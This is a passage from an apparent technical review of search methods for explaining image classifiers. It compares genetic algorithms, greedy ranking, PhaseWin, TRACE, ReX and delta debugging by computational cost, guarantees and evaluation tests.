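NSGA-II can also search for counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a picture that the network assigns to another class. Höllig, Thoma and Kulbach use it this way in *Evolutionary Counterfactual Visual Explanation*, on small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Each chromosome is a picture stored as a list of pixel values, so a 28 × 28 picture has 784 values, each of which can be any shade of grey.

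The search has three objectives: a small average change in pixel values, few changed pixels, and a high probability for the new class. A separate population evolves toward each possible new class, so an image of a digit has nine populations. Random pixel values would look like static, so Höllig and colleagues start from copies of the original picture with its patches shuffled. Their mutation flips, rotates or zooms the picture or changes its contrast. Compared with replacing pixels at random, this mutation increased the hypervolume by more than 10% on average.

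A decisive combination of regions is a restricted counterfactual because it only allows whole regions to be replaced with the fill value. This can remove evidence but can't add anything new. For example, the network might classify a handwritten 4 with an open top as a 9 if a stroke closed the gap. A search over pixel values can add that stroke and so reveal that the network relied on the gap, but a search over visible regions can't.

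Allowing each pixel to take any shade makes the search much larger. A 784-pixel image with 256 shades per pixel has 256^784 possible versions, compared with 2^100 combinations of 100 regions. In their main tests, Höllig and colleagues used 1,000 candidates and 500 generations for each new class, or roughly half a million model evaluations. This freedom also makes it easier to fool the network with changes that mean nothing to a person. Höllig and colleagues note that earlier general-purpose methods often produced such adversarial examples when applied to images.

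Höllig and colleagues compared their method with two others on ten pictures from each collection, and its counterfactuals were closer to the originals on average. They also checked whether the training pictures most similar to each counterfactual belonged to its new class. Their method scored 0.61 for digits and 0.67 for clothing, while the others scored between 0.48 and 0.50. But many of its changes were unnecessary. When they restored the altered pixels one after another, an average of about 80 for digits and 202 for clothing could be restored without affecting the new class. The other methods made about 150 to 160 unnecessary changes for digits and 160 to 170 for clothing.

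## The size of the search and its cost

A picture with n regions has 2^n combinations of visible regions. The table shows how long testing them all would take at 100 masked images per second, roughly the speed of the single graphics card in the E-LIME experiments.

| Regions | Combinations | Time to test all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3 hours |
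| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 360,000 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^20 years |

MOGAE can therefore test every combination in its preliminary search over five regions, but it can only test a sample of the combinations in its main search over 50 or 100 regions.

Small combinations are quicker to check than one might expect from the table. With 100 regions, only 166,751 combinations show three regions or fewer, and testing them all takes about 28 minutes. If a genetic algorithm returns a sufficient combination of four regions, these tests will show whether a smaller one exists. But testing every combination of up to five regions takes nine days, and up to ten takes about 6,000 years.

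### What complexity theory says

A better search method can't always avoid this work. Suppose a network predicts the same label for the whole picture and for one particular combination of five regions, but gives that label the same low probability for every other masked image. A failed test then doesn't show which combination to try next. There are about 75 million combinations of five regions out of 100, and the search has to try half of them on average.

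Deciding whether a given set of pixels is an explanation is DP-complete, according to Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), which draws on an earlier result about causal models. DP is the class of problems that combine two questions, one where a "yes" has a short proof and one where a "no" does. A DP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, so no algorithm solves every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Chockler and colleagues also prove that knowing one explanation doesn't make it easier, in this sense, to find a different one.

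Genetic algorithms test a combination of regions by hiding everything else, so a single model evaluation shows whether the combination is sufficient. Showing that it is minimal is harder, because every smaller subset of it has to fail the test. Showing that it is minimum is harder still, because the search must also rule out smaller combinations that include other regions.

A picture can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient combinations. Chockler and colleagues give the example of a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. If the whole picture is green, any half of its pixels is an explanation. The same test applied to 100 regions instead of pixels gives about 10^29 explanations, the most that 100 regions can have.

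Real pictures seem to have far fewer explanations, at least if the explanations may not overlap. MultEX, a tool by Chockler and colleagues, looked for up to ten separate explanations of ResNet-50's answer for each of 3,923 ImageNet photographs. It most often found three, and found only one for about 8% of the photographs. In a picture of a tennis player, two patches containing part of the racket were each enough for the label "racket", with a confidence of about 0.23. A patch of the player's shorts was also enough, with a confidence of 0.25. A search can find an explanation more easily when there are several, but a search that returns only one might miss the shorts, which reveal a fault in the network.

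These hardness results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to explain. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* reports that its tool, ReX, finds sufficient sets that average 3% to 5% of the image. The paper describes these sets as very close to minimal, but their small size doesn't show that, since an even smaller set might be enough. Without further knowledge of the network, a search that tests a few thousand combinations can't guarantee finding the smallest sufficient set.

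### When greedy search has a guarantee

Submodularity, or diminishing gains, is one property that would provide a guarantee. A region's gain is how much the score rises when that region is added to the visible ones. A score is submodular if a region's gain never grows as more regions become visible.

Greedy search starts with nothing visible and repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. If the score is submodular, never negative, and never falls when a region is added, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with the same number of regions. If the best pair of regions scores 0.95, for example, greedy search finds a pair that scores at least 0.60. The theorem covers only the score for a given number of regions, so greedy search may not find the smallest combination that keeps the label.

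The classifier's probability f isn't submodular in general. The owl network that needs only one eye fits the definition, but the one that needs both violates it, because the second eye adds more than the first. The sheep picture violates it too, because grass adds 0.02 on its own but 0.12 when the body is already visible. Adding a region can also lower the probability, which violates another of the theorem's conditions.

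### Why the combined score can't be submodular

Some searches use a score that rewards sufficiency and necessity equally:

F(S) = f(S) + f(U) − f(U∖S)

This ranks combinations in the same order as the earlier combined score with α = 0.5. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, prove that F can't be submodular unless every region's gain is fixed, whatever else is visible. A short version of the proof compares the gain of a region i when it is the first one added with its gain when it is the last:

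- First: F({i}) − F(∅) = f({i}) − f(∅) + f(U) − f(U∖{i})
- Last: F(U) − F(U∖{i}) = f(U) − f(U∖{i}) + f({i}) − f(∅)

The two gains are equal. If F is submodular, the gain can't rise between first and last, and since it ends where it began, it can't fall either. Each region therefore adds the same amount no matter when it is added, and one could find the best combination by ranking the regions.

The gain in F from adding the sheep's head depends on which regions are already included. The gain is 1.03 when the head is added first, 1.15 when it is added after the body, and 1.03 when it is added last. The rise to 1.15 means that F is not submodular. It occurs because if f has diminishing gains, the necessity half of the score has growing ones. For example, hiding the second of two interchangeable eyes harms the prediction more than hiding the first.

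The proof requires equal weights for sufficiency and necessity. With most of the weight on sufficiency, a score could be submodular if f were, but the owl and sheep examples show that f often isn't.

### Do the two papers disagree?

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, state that both of their scores are submodular and never fall when a region is added. They use this to claim the 63% guarantee for greedy search, but give no proof that the scores have these properties.

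Their scores aren't the same as F. The first, for classification, is a weighted sum of four terms:

- how confident the model is
- how little the selected regions repeat one another
- how well the regions match the target class
- how much the regions matter together

The second, for object detection, is closer to F. Its three terms, each with an adjustable weight, measure how well the selected regions support the detection, how far performance drops when those regions are hidden, and confidence. The proof about F therefore doesn't directly refute either claim.

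But the confidence term makes both claims doubtful. To calculate it, Gupta and colleagues add random noise to the network's weights and measure how sensitive the output is. They then rescale the results so that the most uncertain image in a batch gets a confidence of 0 and the least uncertain gets 1. The same combination can therefore get a different score when the batch contains different images. Submodularity applies only to scores that depend on the combination alone, so the claim would at least need a fixed batch and fixed noise. Even then, nothing in the formula prevents confidence from falling when another region becomes visible. For the detection score to be submodular, the confidence term would also have to cancel every growing gain in the other two terms, which there is no reason to expect.

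Measurements also count against submodularity. If a score is submodular, each step of a greedy search gains no more than the step before. Gu and colleagues plotted the gains for one picture with two models that locate objects from text. With Grounding DINO, the gains mostly shrank but sometimes grew, while with Florence-2 they tended to grow as the search went on. One picture is little evidence of what is typical, but any increase in the gain rules out submodularity in that case.

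Gu and colleagues base their own guarantee on a different assumption, that the regions form groups and the first visible region from each group brings most of the gain. The symmetry of F limits this assumption too. If every group has at least two regions, the picture can be split so that each half contains a region from every group, and each half should then have nearly the full score. But under the formula for F, the scores of any two complementary halves add up to one full score, apart from the small score of a fully hidden picture. The regions revealed after the first in each group must therefore contribute at least half of the total.

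Greedy search can still work well without a guarantee, as can a genetic algorithm. However, users have to judge either one by its results.

### Counting model evaluations

The usual measure of computation is the number of masked images the classifier has to process. E-LIME scores 100 starting strings and then 100 children in each of 50 generations, which makes 5,100 model evaluations. Nematzadeh and colleagues report 4,651 for MOGAE.

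Greedy search tests 100 regions in the first round, 99 in the second, and so on. A full ranking of 100 regions therefore takes 5,050 evaluations when f is the score. The combined score F needs two evaluations per candidate, so it takes twice as many.

| Method | Regions | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| MOXIE | about 100 | 2,500 |
| EGAE, canker leaf | 50 | 3,950 |
| MOGAE | 50 or 100 | 4,651 |
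| Greedy ranking by f | 100 | 5,050 |
| E-LIME | 100 | 5,100 |
| EGAE, canker leaf | 100 | 6,214 |
| Greedy ranking by F | 100 | 10,100 |

The number of evaluations EGAE needs depends on the image and how it is divided into regions. On three skin images with 100 regions each, it averaged between 5,337 and 7,053 evaluations. MOGAE uses the same number however many regions there are. With 100 regions, it needs fewer evaluations than EGAE for many images, but EGAE needed fewer on the leaf with greening disease.

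EvEx needs far more computation because it runs LIME for every chromosome. With 80 chromosomes, up to 200 generations and 200 masked images for each LIME explanation, a full run could take about 3.2 million evaluations.

Greedy search can stop as soon as the label returns, an advantage the table doesn't show. If ten regions are enough, it needs only 955 evaluations, less than a fifth of E-LIME's total. A genetic algorithm with a fixed number of generations uses the same number of evaluations whether the answer contains three regions or sixty. The extra evaluations are worthwhile only if they find combinations that greedy search misses, such as pairs of regions that add nothing separately.

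### Conflicting running times

Wang and colleagues found that E-LIME, which uses a genetic algorithm, was faster than LIME. Its fastest run took 33 seconds and its slowest average was 51 seconds, while they give 10 minutes for LIME. But when Nematzadeh and colleagues timed three methods, including a genetic algorithm, on an image of one leaf with canker, LIME was by far the fastest.

| Method | Masked images | Time | Time per image |
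|---|---|---|---|
| E-LIME | 5,100 | 33–51 s | 0.007–0.010 s |
| LIME, according to Wang and colleagues | not stated | 600 s | unknown |
| LIME, according to Nematzadeh and colleagues | 4,651 | 120 s | 0.026 s |
| MOGAE | 4,651 | 1,025 s | 0.220 s |
| EGAE, 50 regions | 3,950 | 777 s | 0.197 s |
| EGAE, 100 regions | 6,214 | 1,194 s | 0.192 s |

The time per image varies about thirtyfold, while the number of images varies by less than a factor of two, so the differences in total time come mainly from how fast each program processed an image.

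Part of the gap between the two papers is due to hardware. Wang and colleagues used a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card, but Nematzadeh and colleagues list only an ordinary processor, which runs neural networks much more slowly.

MOGAE may have taken more than eight times as long as LIME because it sent images to the network one at a time rather than in batches. The standard LIME program sends masked images in groups, while MOGAE is described as scoring each candidate after creating it. If that means one call to the network per image, the fixed overhead of each call could account for most of the time. Hardware can't explain the difference, since both methods ran the same network on the same number of images in the same computing environment. The sorting in NSGA-II is also an unlikely cause, because comparing the 35 old and 46 new candidates with one another on two objectives takes about 13,000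 comparisons per iteration, or 1.3 million in total, which should take seconds rather than a quarter of an hour.

Wang and colleagues give a time of 10 minutes for LIME, which is harder to interpret because they don't state how many masked images it used. At E-LIME's speed, 10 minutes would be enough for at least 60,000 images. Ribeiro and colleagues also reported around 10 minutes for an image network when they introduced LIME in 2016, so Wang and colleagues may have taken the figure from that paper rather than measured it themselves. If so, the comparison is partly between computers several years apart.

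E-LIME processes thousands of masked images, so its speed can't come mainly from avoiding LIME's sampling of many masked images, which is the reason Wang and colleagues give. LIME's remaining step, fitting a linear model with 100 coefficients, takes very little time. The two methods should therefore take about equally long with the same network, hardware, batching and number of images.

Nematzadeh and colleagues regard evaluation counts as a fairer measure than running time, and these figures support that view. But giving LIME the same number of images can overstate how much computation it needs. On one skin image, increasing LIME's masked images from 4,651 to 7,053 changed its error only from 0.78 to 0.79, where 0 is a perfect match with the clinicians' outline, so LIME might have done just as well with far fewer images.

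The counts also don't show how much of the work must be done in sequence. LIME can choose all its masks in advance and process them in any order, on many machines at once. A genetic algorithm must score one generation before breeding the next, so E-LIME needs at least 51 rounds. A full greedy ranking of 100 regions needs 100 rounds. This matters most for a model available only online. If each request takes half a second, E-LIME waits about 26 seconds when it sends a whole generation at once, but more than 42 minutes when it sends one image at a time.

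### Lowering the cost

Batching is the simplest improvement because it doesn't change the search. The children in a generation are independent, so the program can build their masked images together and pass them to the network as one group. If MOGAE had processed images as fast as LIME did on the same machine, its 4,651 evaluations would have taken about two minutes instead of 17.

Caching avoids repeated work by storing f(S) for every string the program has scored and looking it up when the string appears again. E-LIME copies about one pair of parents in ten. If mutation then changes one child in five, about 8% of all children are exact copies of strings already scored, and skipping these alone would save some 400 evaluations. The savings grow as the strings in the population become more alike. MOGAE's fronts may contain duplicates, which suggests that repeats are common late in the search.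 Caching works only if the fill is the same every time, so it doesn't suit random noise.

Early stopping can save more computation. If E-LIME stopped after 30 of its 50 generations, it would need about 40% less. MOGAE always runs for 100 iterations, even on the leaf with black spot, where it found very good candidates at the start. A rule that stops the search after ten generations without improvement would save time on easy pictures. But it could stop too early when two regions matter only together, because the search may stall for many generations before both appear in the same string.

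Testing the regions individually first can give the search a better starting population. Showing each of 100 regions alone and then hiding each one from the full picture takes 200 evaluations, about 4% of E-LIME's budget. The program can rank the regions by these results and start with strings that show the top five, ten or twenty. It can also include the full picture, so that at least one candidate keeps the label. Filling the whole population this way would be unwise, because all the strings would share the ranking's errors. Keeping half of them random lets the search find regions that the ranking missed.

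A surrogate model predicts f(S) from combinations the network has already scored, using less computation than the network itself. The search could breed 1,000 children, use the surrogate to pick the 100 most promising, and run only those through the network. The surrogate must be simple enough to train on a few thousand examples. A linear model has only 101 parameters, but it is essentially LIME and can't represent two horns that count only as a pair. Adding a term for every pair of regions raises the total to 5,051 parameters, about the same as the number of evaluations E-LIME has available for training. A surrogate could therefore screen out the combinations that make a genetic algorithm worthwhile. Sending some randomly chosen children to the network as well would reduce this risk, and the network should always score the final answer.

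## Other ways to search the same combinations

A genetic algorithm creates new combinations from the best ones it has tested. Other searches rank the regions, sample combinations of a fixed size, split the image into smaller and smaller parts, or start from the full image and remove groups. Many of them need fewer model evaluations, and some return combinations with properties that a genetic algorithm can't guarantee.

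### Greedy ranking from both ends

*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up greedy search with LIMA, which fills the ranking from both ends. In each round, LIMA scores every remaining region and gives the best one the next place from the top. It then takes the eight regions that scored worst, scores each together with the regions already at the bottom, and gives the weakest the next place from the bottom.

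With 49 regions, LIMA scores 805 candidates, compared with 1,225 for ordinary greedy search. With 100 regions, it would score 2,934 instead of 5,050. The reduction can approach but never exceed half, so the number of candidates still grows with the square of the number of regions.

Two of the four terms in LIMA's score matter most. One measures how well the selected regions match the target class, and the other measures how much the match weakens when those regions are hidden, so each candidate takes two model evaluations. The second term helps the search find regions that matter only together. In the goat example, revealing one horn adds nothing to f(S), so f(S) alone scores a horn the same as a patch of sky. But hiding one horn from the full picture lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.55, so a score that includes necessity rewards selecting the first horn.

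Both terms miss some other interactions. Suppose a network recognises a goat from either both horns or both ears. Showing one horn doesn't raise the network's score for "goat", and hiding one doesn't lower it because the ears are still visible. Greedy search then finds a pair only after it has revealed one of the four parts by accident. Chen and colleagues don't assume diminishing gains, so LIMA isn't guaranteed to get close to the best combination.

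### PhaseWin: rescoring only a few regions

Ordinary greedy search rescores every remaining region in every round, although most of them have no chance of being chosen. PhaseWin, which Gu and colleagues introduced in a conference paper and analysed more fully in June 2026, works in phases instead:

1. It scores all remaining regions and accepts the best one.
2. It compares the other gains with the winner's. Regions with large gains enter a pool, those with tiny gains drop out, and the rest wait for the next phase.
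3. It puts the top 16 regions of the pool in a window and rescores only the leaders, accepting those whose gains are still large.
4. When a rescored gain falls too low, it ends the phase and screens all waiting regions again.

Rescoring detects redundant regions. If either eye of an owl is enough for the prediction, both score high in the first screening, but the second adds almost nothing once the first is visible. A region that becomes useful only after others are visible is harder to detect, because it may already have been dropped. Gu and colleagues set the threshold for dropping regions so low that this rarely happens.

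Each phase needs one full screening, so for a fixed number of phases, the computation grows in proportion to the number of regions. The proof relies on the same assumption about groups of regions as the guarantee, with the number of groups fixed. This assumption seems doubtful when the image is divided very finely, because the first visible region of an eye may show too little to bring most of the gain.

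On ResNet-101 with 50 requested regions, PhaseWin averaged 908 model evaluations, compared with 1,744 for greedy search. PhaseWin's ranking was slightly worse, with an average probability of 0.767 as regions appeared in order, compared with 0.793 for greedy search.

A later experiment by the same group used 64 regions, and the number of evaluations rose to about 1,750 and 4,080. Greedy search with two evaluations per candidate takes n(n + 1) evaluations, so these totals correspond to about 41 and 63 actual regions (SLIC often produces fewer than requested). The number of regions rose by about half, while PhaseWin's evaluations nearly doubled, growing faster than linearly but more slowly than greedy search's. This comparison is rough because other settings may have differed.

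### TRACE: learning which regions to sample

A greedy ranking can miss the best combination of eight regions because its top eight must include its top four. TRACE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, avoids this constraint by searching directly for the best combination of exactly k regions. In their image-classification experiments, k was 8, out of 64 regions.

TRACE gives each region i a number θᵢ, which starts at zero. To draw a combination, it adds random noise to every θᵢ and shows the k regions with the highest totals. Each round draws 32 combinations, scores them by f(S) and keeps the best seven. If pᵢ is the share of those seven that show region i, the update is:

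qᵢ = 0.95 × pᵢ + 0.05 × k/n

new θᵢ = 0.3 × old θᵢ + 0.7 × log(qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ))

Regions that appear often among the best seven combinations are more likely to be chosen in the next round. The k/n term gives the other regions some chance of being chosen too. After five rounds, or 160 model evaluations, TRACE returns the best combination it has tested.

TRACE is very close to a genetic algorithm. Both score a generation of combinations, select the best and use them to produce the next. But TRACE replaces crossover and mutation with a list of n numbers that records how often each region appears in the selected combinations, but not which regions appear together. If half of the selected combinations show both horns and the other half show both ears, all four parts get the same θᵢ, and many new combinations will show one horn and one ear. Uniform crossover causes the same problem. Single-point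 crossover often avoids it when the two regions are close together in the string.

The small samples also make the search more random. If chance alone decided which regions appeared in the best seven combinations, about 25 of the 64 regions would appear in none of them. One update then cuts each missing region's chance of appearing in a later combination from 12.5% to about 2%.

Gu and colleagues tested different settings on 100 photographs, starting a greedy ranking from TRACE's combination. The table shows the average probability as regions appeared in ranked order. Greedy search alone scored 0.839.

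| Rounds × combinations | TRACE evaluations | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32 | 32 | 0.846 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 0.841 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 0.854 |
| 3 × 32 | 96 | 0.863 |
| 5 × 32 | 160 | 0.872 |
| 5 × 64 | 320 | 0.873 |

With one round, TRACE never uses its update, so the first row is the best of 32 random combinations. That was already a better starting point than the one greedy search found, and it did slightly better than five rounds of eight combinations. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from testing more combinations rather than from learning. Testing 160 random combinations would show whether it does.

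TRACE can't guarantee that its answer is the best. Gu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of all combinations reach at least 80% of the best score, 160 random draws have an 80% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.2% do, the chance is 27%. They estimate that the updates would raise that 27% to 57%, but this assumes that each round multiplies the odds of drawing a good combination by 1.5.

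On average, only 43% of the four highest-ranked regions in TRACE's eight-region answer also appeared in its four-region answer. Good smaller combinations may not be contained in good larger ones, which would count against greedy rankings, or TRACE may find different answers by chance. Comparing two runs with the same number of regions would help distinguish these explanations.

Gu and colleagues also offer CoPAIR, which searches pairs systematically. It merges 64 regions into 16 larger groups, scores each group alone, and then tests every pair among the best 14, which takes 107 evaluations. It may add a third group if the best pair scores too low. CoPAIR can find two horns that matter only together, as long as both of their groups are among the best 14. Because its groups are coarse, it works better as a starting point for greedy search or PhaseWin than as an explanation.

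### ReX: splitting the picture where it matters

ReX doesn't need a segmentation. It splits the picture into four random rectangles and tests the 14 combinations that show some but not all of them. By default, it takes the smallest combination that keeps the label and splits its rectangles in the same way. If the network needs two rectangles together, ReX splits one while keeping the other whole, then does the reverse. It stops splitting when the parts contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four matter equally.

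ReX ranks parts by their causal responsibility. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* defines this as 1 divided by the number of parts in the smallest explanation that contains the part. If a network needs both eyes to recognize an owl, each eye gets 1/2, and if either is enough, each gets 1. But the paper's description of the algorithm uses a different formula, 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other parts that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the label. Under that formula, each eye gets 1 if both are needed and 1/2 if either is enough. The paper's worked example follows the definition, so ReX presumably does too.

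A single random split can cut through the important object, so ReX repeats the process from 20 random starts and averages the results into a ranking of pixels. It then reveals pixels from the top of the ranking until the network predicts the original label again. The revealed pixels are therefore always sufficient for that label, though they may include some that aren't needed.

In one photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person, the rear tyre was enough for the label. The ranking had a second peak on the other side of the person, from which ReX could extract an explanation made up of the front tyre and a sliver of the rear one.

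In the worst case, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but a typical run should need far fewer. If every split of a 224 × 224 picture were even and one rectangle always sufficed, 20 starts would take about 2,000 evaluations. Revealing pixels one at a time until 3.3% were visible, the average for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, would take about 1,700 more. The total, about 3,700, is somewhat less than E-LIME uses. ReX took about six seconds per image on an Nvidia A40 graphics card.

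### Growing a connected combination

A search over separate regions can return patches scattered across the picture, which may be hard to interpret. Halmazňa's bachelor's thesis at Masaryk University, *Vysvětlitelnost modelů pro zpracování obrazu pomocí lokální selekce vlastností* (2026), therefore allows only combinations whose regions form one connected area. This suits objects such as tumours, which are continuous masses of cells.

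The search starts from a promising region and adds neighbouring regions until the combination reaches a size the user has chosen. It looks for decisive combinations by hiding each candidate and measuring the fall in log(f / (1 − f)), where f is the predicted probability. This scale magnifies changes near certainty, so even a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 counts as 2.3.

Halmazňa compares several ways of choosing neighbours. In tree search, each branch adds one neighbour. The algorithm follows a branch, completes the combination at random, scores it and updates every branch along the way. It then favours branches with a high value of:

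branch score + 1.4 × √(ln N / v)

Here v is the number of visits to the branch and N is the number of visits to the point where it begins. The second term is large for rarely visited branches, so the search keeps trying alternatives. A version called graph search merges branches that reach the same combination in different orders.

Bandit search uses a similar formula but permanently adds one region after each batch of trials. Lookahead tests short sequences of additions before choosing the next region. The table shows the average rank of five of the seven methods Halmazňa compared on 100 photographs, where 1 is best.

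| Search | 15 regions | 30 regions | 60 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random growth | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Greedy | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Graph search | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Lookahead | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Bandit search | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Graph search did worse than greedy search at 60 regions, despite having a budget of 100,000 evaluations. Greedy search should need a few thousand at most, because it tests only the neighbours of the current combination at each step. Graph search probably did worse because the number of possible paths grows so quickly that it visits most of them only once or twice. Bandit search had the same budget but did much better, probably because each permanent choice leaves less to explore. Keeping many alternatives open, as a genetic algorithm also does, can waste evaluations when the target combination is large.

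### Delta debugging: removing what isn't needed

Programmers use delta debugging to reduce an input that crashes a program to a small part that still crashes it. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image classifiers, preserving the predicted label instead of the crash. The search starts with every unit active and tries to remove half of them. If neither half can be removed without changing the label, it tries smaller groups. After each successful removal, it starts again with halves of what is left.

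For example, suppose there are eight units and only the second and fourth are needed to keep the label. Removing units 1 to 4 changes the label, but removing units 5 to 8 doesn't, so the search removes units 5 to 8. Removing either half of the remaining four changes the label, so the search tries single units and removes the first. It later removes the third in the same way and finishes with units 2 and 4 after 11 tests.

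The result always keeps the label, and removing any single unit from it changes the label, but a smaller sufficient set may still exist. For M units, the number of tests grows roughly as M log M in good cases and as M² in the worst case.

When units contribute independently to the class scores, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once. They say this gives the same guarantee, but it doesn't always. Suppose units A and B each add 2 to the predicted class's lead over its rival, and unit C subtracts 3, so the lead is 1. Removing A or B alone changes the label, so the search keeps both and then removes C. The lead is now 4, and either A or B alone would be enough to keep the label. Repeating the pass until no more units can be removed would fix this.

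DD-CAM searches over units inside the network, so it doesn't need a fill value, but a sufficient set of units may not correspond to a sufficient set of image regions. In a convolutional network, each unit is a map that responds to some pattern anywhere in the picture. In a vision transformer, the units are the representations of image patches just before the last block. Earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, and DD-CAM always keeps a separate summary token. A few patches may therefore seem sufficient because information from the rest of the picture is still present.

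The search itself would work just as well on image regions, with one model evaluation per test. For 100 regions, it would need between several hundred and about 10,000 evaluations.

### When a genetic algorithm is still the better choice

None of the papers on PhaseWin, TRACE, ReX, DD-CAM or connected combinations compares its method with a genetic algorithm. Chowdhury and Dubey gave MOXIE and LIME equal budgets, but LIME fits a linear model instead of searching for a combination. The counts below therefore show what each method used, not what it would need to match the others.

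| Search | Regions | Model evaluations | What is certain about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 64 | 160 | Best combination tested |
| PhaseWin | 50 | about 900 | Nothing without its assumptions |
| LIMA | 49 | up to 1,660 | Nothing |
| ReX | none fixed in advance | about 3,700 (estimate) | Keeps the label |
| E-LIME | 100 | 5,100 | Best combination tested |

Strong interactions between regions favour a genetic algorithm over greedy search, but less clearly over the other methods. One example is the goat that a network recognises from either both horns or both ears. If each region starts out visible with probability one half, 44% of a genetic algorithm's first strings show at least one complete pair. Only about 3% of TRACE's first combinations do, because they show 8 regions out of 64. But delta debugging starts with both pairs visible and always ends with one of them, so it would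 solve this case without relying on chance.

When extra regions count against the label, delta debugging can miss a smaller sufficient combination, just as trimming one region at a time can. A genetic algorithm can reach that combination from a different string, so its advantage is clearest when neither adding nor removing regions step by step leads to the best combination. How often that happens in trained networks is unknown.

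Having several objectives is a better reason to use a genetic algorithm, though size and confidence alone may not justify one. A single greedy run also produces a set of trade-offs between these two, because each stage of the ranking is a combination with its own size and confidence. Running TRACE separately for 20 sizes would take 3,200 evaluations, fewer than MOGAE uses for one front. A genetic algorithm becomes more attractive with a third objective, such as keeping the label under several fills, because it can search for all three without fixed weights.

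None of these alternatives needs gradients, but some need more than probabilities. DD-CAM has to switch off units inside the network, and LIMA compares feature vectors. For a model that returns only probabilities, the realistic alternatives are greedy search, PhaseWin, TRACE, ReX and delta debugging on image regions.

A fair test would give every method the same picture, fill, score and number of evaluations, and run the random methods several times. It should also score 5,100 random combinations, to show how much of a genetic algorithm's success comes from breeding rather than from the number of attempts.

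## Comparison with gradient and perturbation attribution

Researchers can compare two searches for the same combination of regions directly by their values of f(S). Comparing a search with Grad-CAM or LIME is harder, because those methods return scores rather than a combination, and nobody knows for certain which regions the network relied on. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and which method performs best often depends on the test.

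### Insertion and deletion curves

An insertion curve plots the probability of the original class as the regions of a fully hidden picture are revealed, most important first. If the ranking is good, the probability rises early and the area under the curve is large. A deletion curve plots the same probability as the regions of the full picture are hidden in the same order, so a good ranking gives a small area.

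For example, if the four regions in the invented sheep picture from the section on fitness are equally large, the area is the average of the four probabilities.

| Test and order | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion: head, body, grass, sky | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Insertion: grass, body, head, sky | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
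| Deletion: head, body, grass, sky | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Deletion: grass, body, head, sky | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Ranking the head first scores best on both the insertion and deletion tests. Insertion measures how quickly the top regions become enough to produce the prediction, and deletion measures how quickly hiding them changes it. Both tests measure the network's behavior rather than people's expectations, but they rely on masked images, so a misleading fill can distort the results.

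Drawing the insertion and deletion curves also requires a ranking of regions, but a genetic algorithm usually returns a single combination, which gives only one point on each curve. For the head and body, the points are 0.95 on the insertion curve and 0.05 on the deletion curve. A fair comparison would test the same number of top-ranked regions from Grad-CAM or LIME.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* argues that deletion is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. A photograph of a starfish has a high insertion score of 0.97 but also a fairly high deletion score of 0.32. ReX found four separate patches in it that were each sufficient for the prediction, so the prediction doesn't change until deletion has damaged all four. A photograph of a bison with only one such patch has a deletion score of 0.10. This is a good reason not to compare deletion scores between pictures. Within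 one picture, the test can still show which ranking sooner finds a combination of regions whose deletion changes the prediction.

### Expert outlines

To evaluate MOGAE, Nematzadeh and colleagues again measure the Euclidean distance between each explanation and an expert's outline of the relevant area. If both are black-and-white masks, this is the square root of the number of pixels on which they disagree, so 100 wrong pixels give an error of 10 and 400 give an error of 20. They then divide by the error of an explanation that doesn't overlap the outline at all, so scores range from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

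An explanation can be faithful to the network and still match the outline of the diseased area poorly. On a leaf with greening disease, LIME marked some of the diseased area as evidence against the diagnosis. Nematzadeh and colleagues call this a critical shortcoming, but the network may have treated that area as evidence against greening. Hiding the area and checking whether the predicted probability of greening rises would test this with one model evaluation.

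Scoring explanations against an outline can also penalise a correct explanation for being small. Experts marked two infected areas on the leaf with canker. If either area is enough for the prediction, a minimal explanation shows only one and scores lower for omitting the other. Some of the ReX experiments instead measure the share of the explanation that lies inside the outline, which can reward an explanation too much for being small, since a single pixel inside the outline gets a perfect score.

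Adding something irrelevant to a picture tests an explanation without relying on opinion. The ReX experiments include photographs with an added black patch that leaves the label unchanged. With ResNet-50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch on average, compared with 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, scored 92% even though its explanations covered two thirds of the picture. Pixels chosen at random would score 90% if the patch covered a tenth of the picture, so these percentages mean little without the size of the patch.

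### Retraining tests

A retraining test hides the top-ranked pixels in every training picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures how far its accuracy falls. The best-known version is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Because the new network was trained on masked pictures, a fall in accuracy is less likely to come from their unusual appearance.

But the test examines a different network from the one that made the predictions. If the original recognised cats by their ears, the new one may learn to use their tails, and its accuracy may hardly change even though the explanations were correct. The test also needs an explanation for every training picture. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures, E-LIME would need about 6 billion model evaluations, which would take nearly two years at 100 per second.

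### The circularity problem

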